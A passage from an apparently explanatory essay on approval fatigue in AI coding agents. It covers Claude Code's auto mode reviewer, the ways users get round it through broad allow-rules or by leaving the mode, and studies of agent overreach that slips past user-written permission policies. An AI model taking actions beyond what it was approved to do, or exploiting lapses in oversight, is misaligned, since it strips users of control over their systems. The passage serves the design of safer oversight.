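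b + (1 − b) × 0.0057 = 0.01

This gives b = 0.0043, or about 38 hours a year in bypass without substitute protection. Five years in bypass, as on Deepwater Horizon, is more than a thousand times that yearly allowance.

Claude Code has some counterparts to these controls. Its auto mode ignores very broad allow-rules, but the rules remain in the settings file and apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Anthropic says its list of suspended rules is a best effort and will inevitably be incomplete.

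Auto mode also has prohibitions that the user can't waive while it is on. For example, the reviewer should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks. A user who wants to do this has to run the command by hand or leave auto mode. Running it by hand skips the reviewer for only that command, but leaving auto mode removes the reviewer from everything that follows. Prohibiting something people regularly need could therefore lead them to bypass the reviewer more often.

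Administrators can add their own prohibitions, choose the default mode for the whole organisation or disable auto mode. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a set of customer stories published by Anthropic, describes an engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health who configured auto mode not to approve emails and chat messages to other people. Setting a default mode gives administrators only weak control if users can still switch to bypass.

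Unlike a plant override, an allow-rule saved in a settings file doesn't expire by itself or require a substitute safeguard. A team could permit bypass only inside a disposable container without production passwords, end the bypass when the session ends, and record who used it and why. People would still bypass the reviewer, but a hazard that got through could do much less damage.

### When easier approval hides real risk

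A team that reduces prompts to discourage bypassing can add risk if it does so with "always allow" options. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) argues that these options reduce fatigue but "silently widen the trusted surface". A user who permanently allows Python after 20 harmless scripts has also allowed the next script, whatever it does. Because the agent no longer stops for approval, the user gets fewer interruptions but no sign of the added risk.

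Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because users may be approving requests out of fatigue. If a tired user approves 50 requests without reading them, a guardrail that learns from those approvals as if they were consent will automatically allow more such actions in future.

Letting people write their own rules in advance isn't a reliable solution either. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared such rules with approval of each action and with automated review. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions, and their own rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants set most of their rules to "ask", so they made those decisions while the agent was running, and they approved most of the overreach themselves.

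A less strict guardrail can also make people less watchful. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students whose aid was prone to misses accepted its silence in only 5% of the cases where it had missed a failure. They caught the rest because they knew about the misses and could see the gauge. Agent users may not know about the misses or have anything like the gauge to check. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, so a hazard that the reviewer misses may go unnoticed for hours.

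This weakens the case for the milder guardrail in the table above, because some of the 15% of hazards it misses may do more damage before anyone reacts. Giving the reviewer better evidence can avoid this tradeoff.

Human approval may still be worth having for a few actions. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and Vorwerck describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode for such work and checks every call. The tester study suggests this won't work well if the dangerous command comes after 50 routine ones. A team that relies on human approval for its most serious actions should keep routine prompts out of the same session, and could occasionally insert harmless test prompts to check that people still read what they approve.
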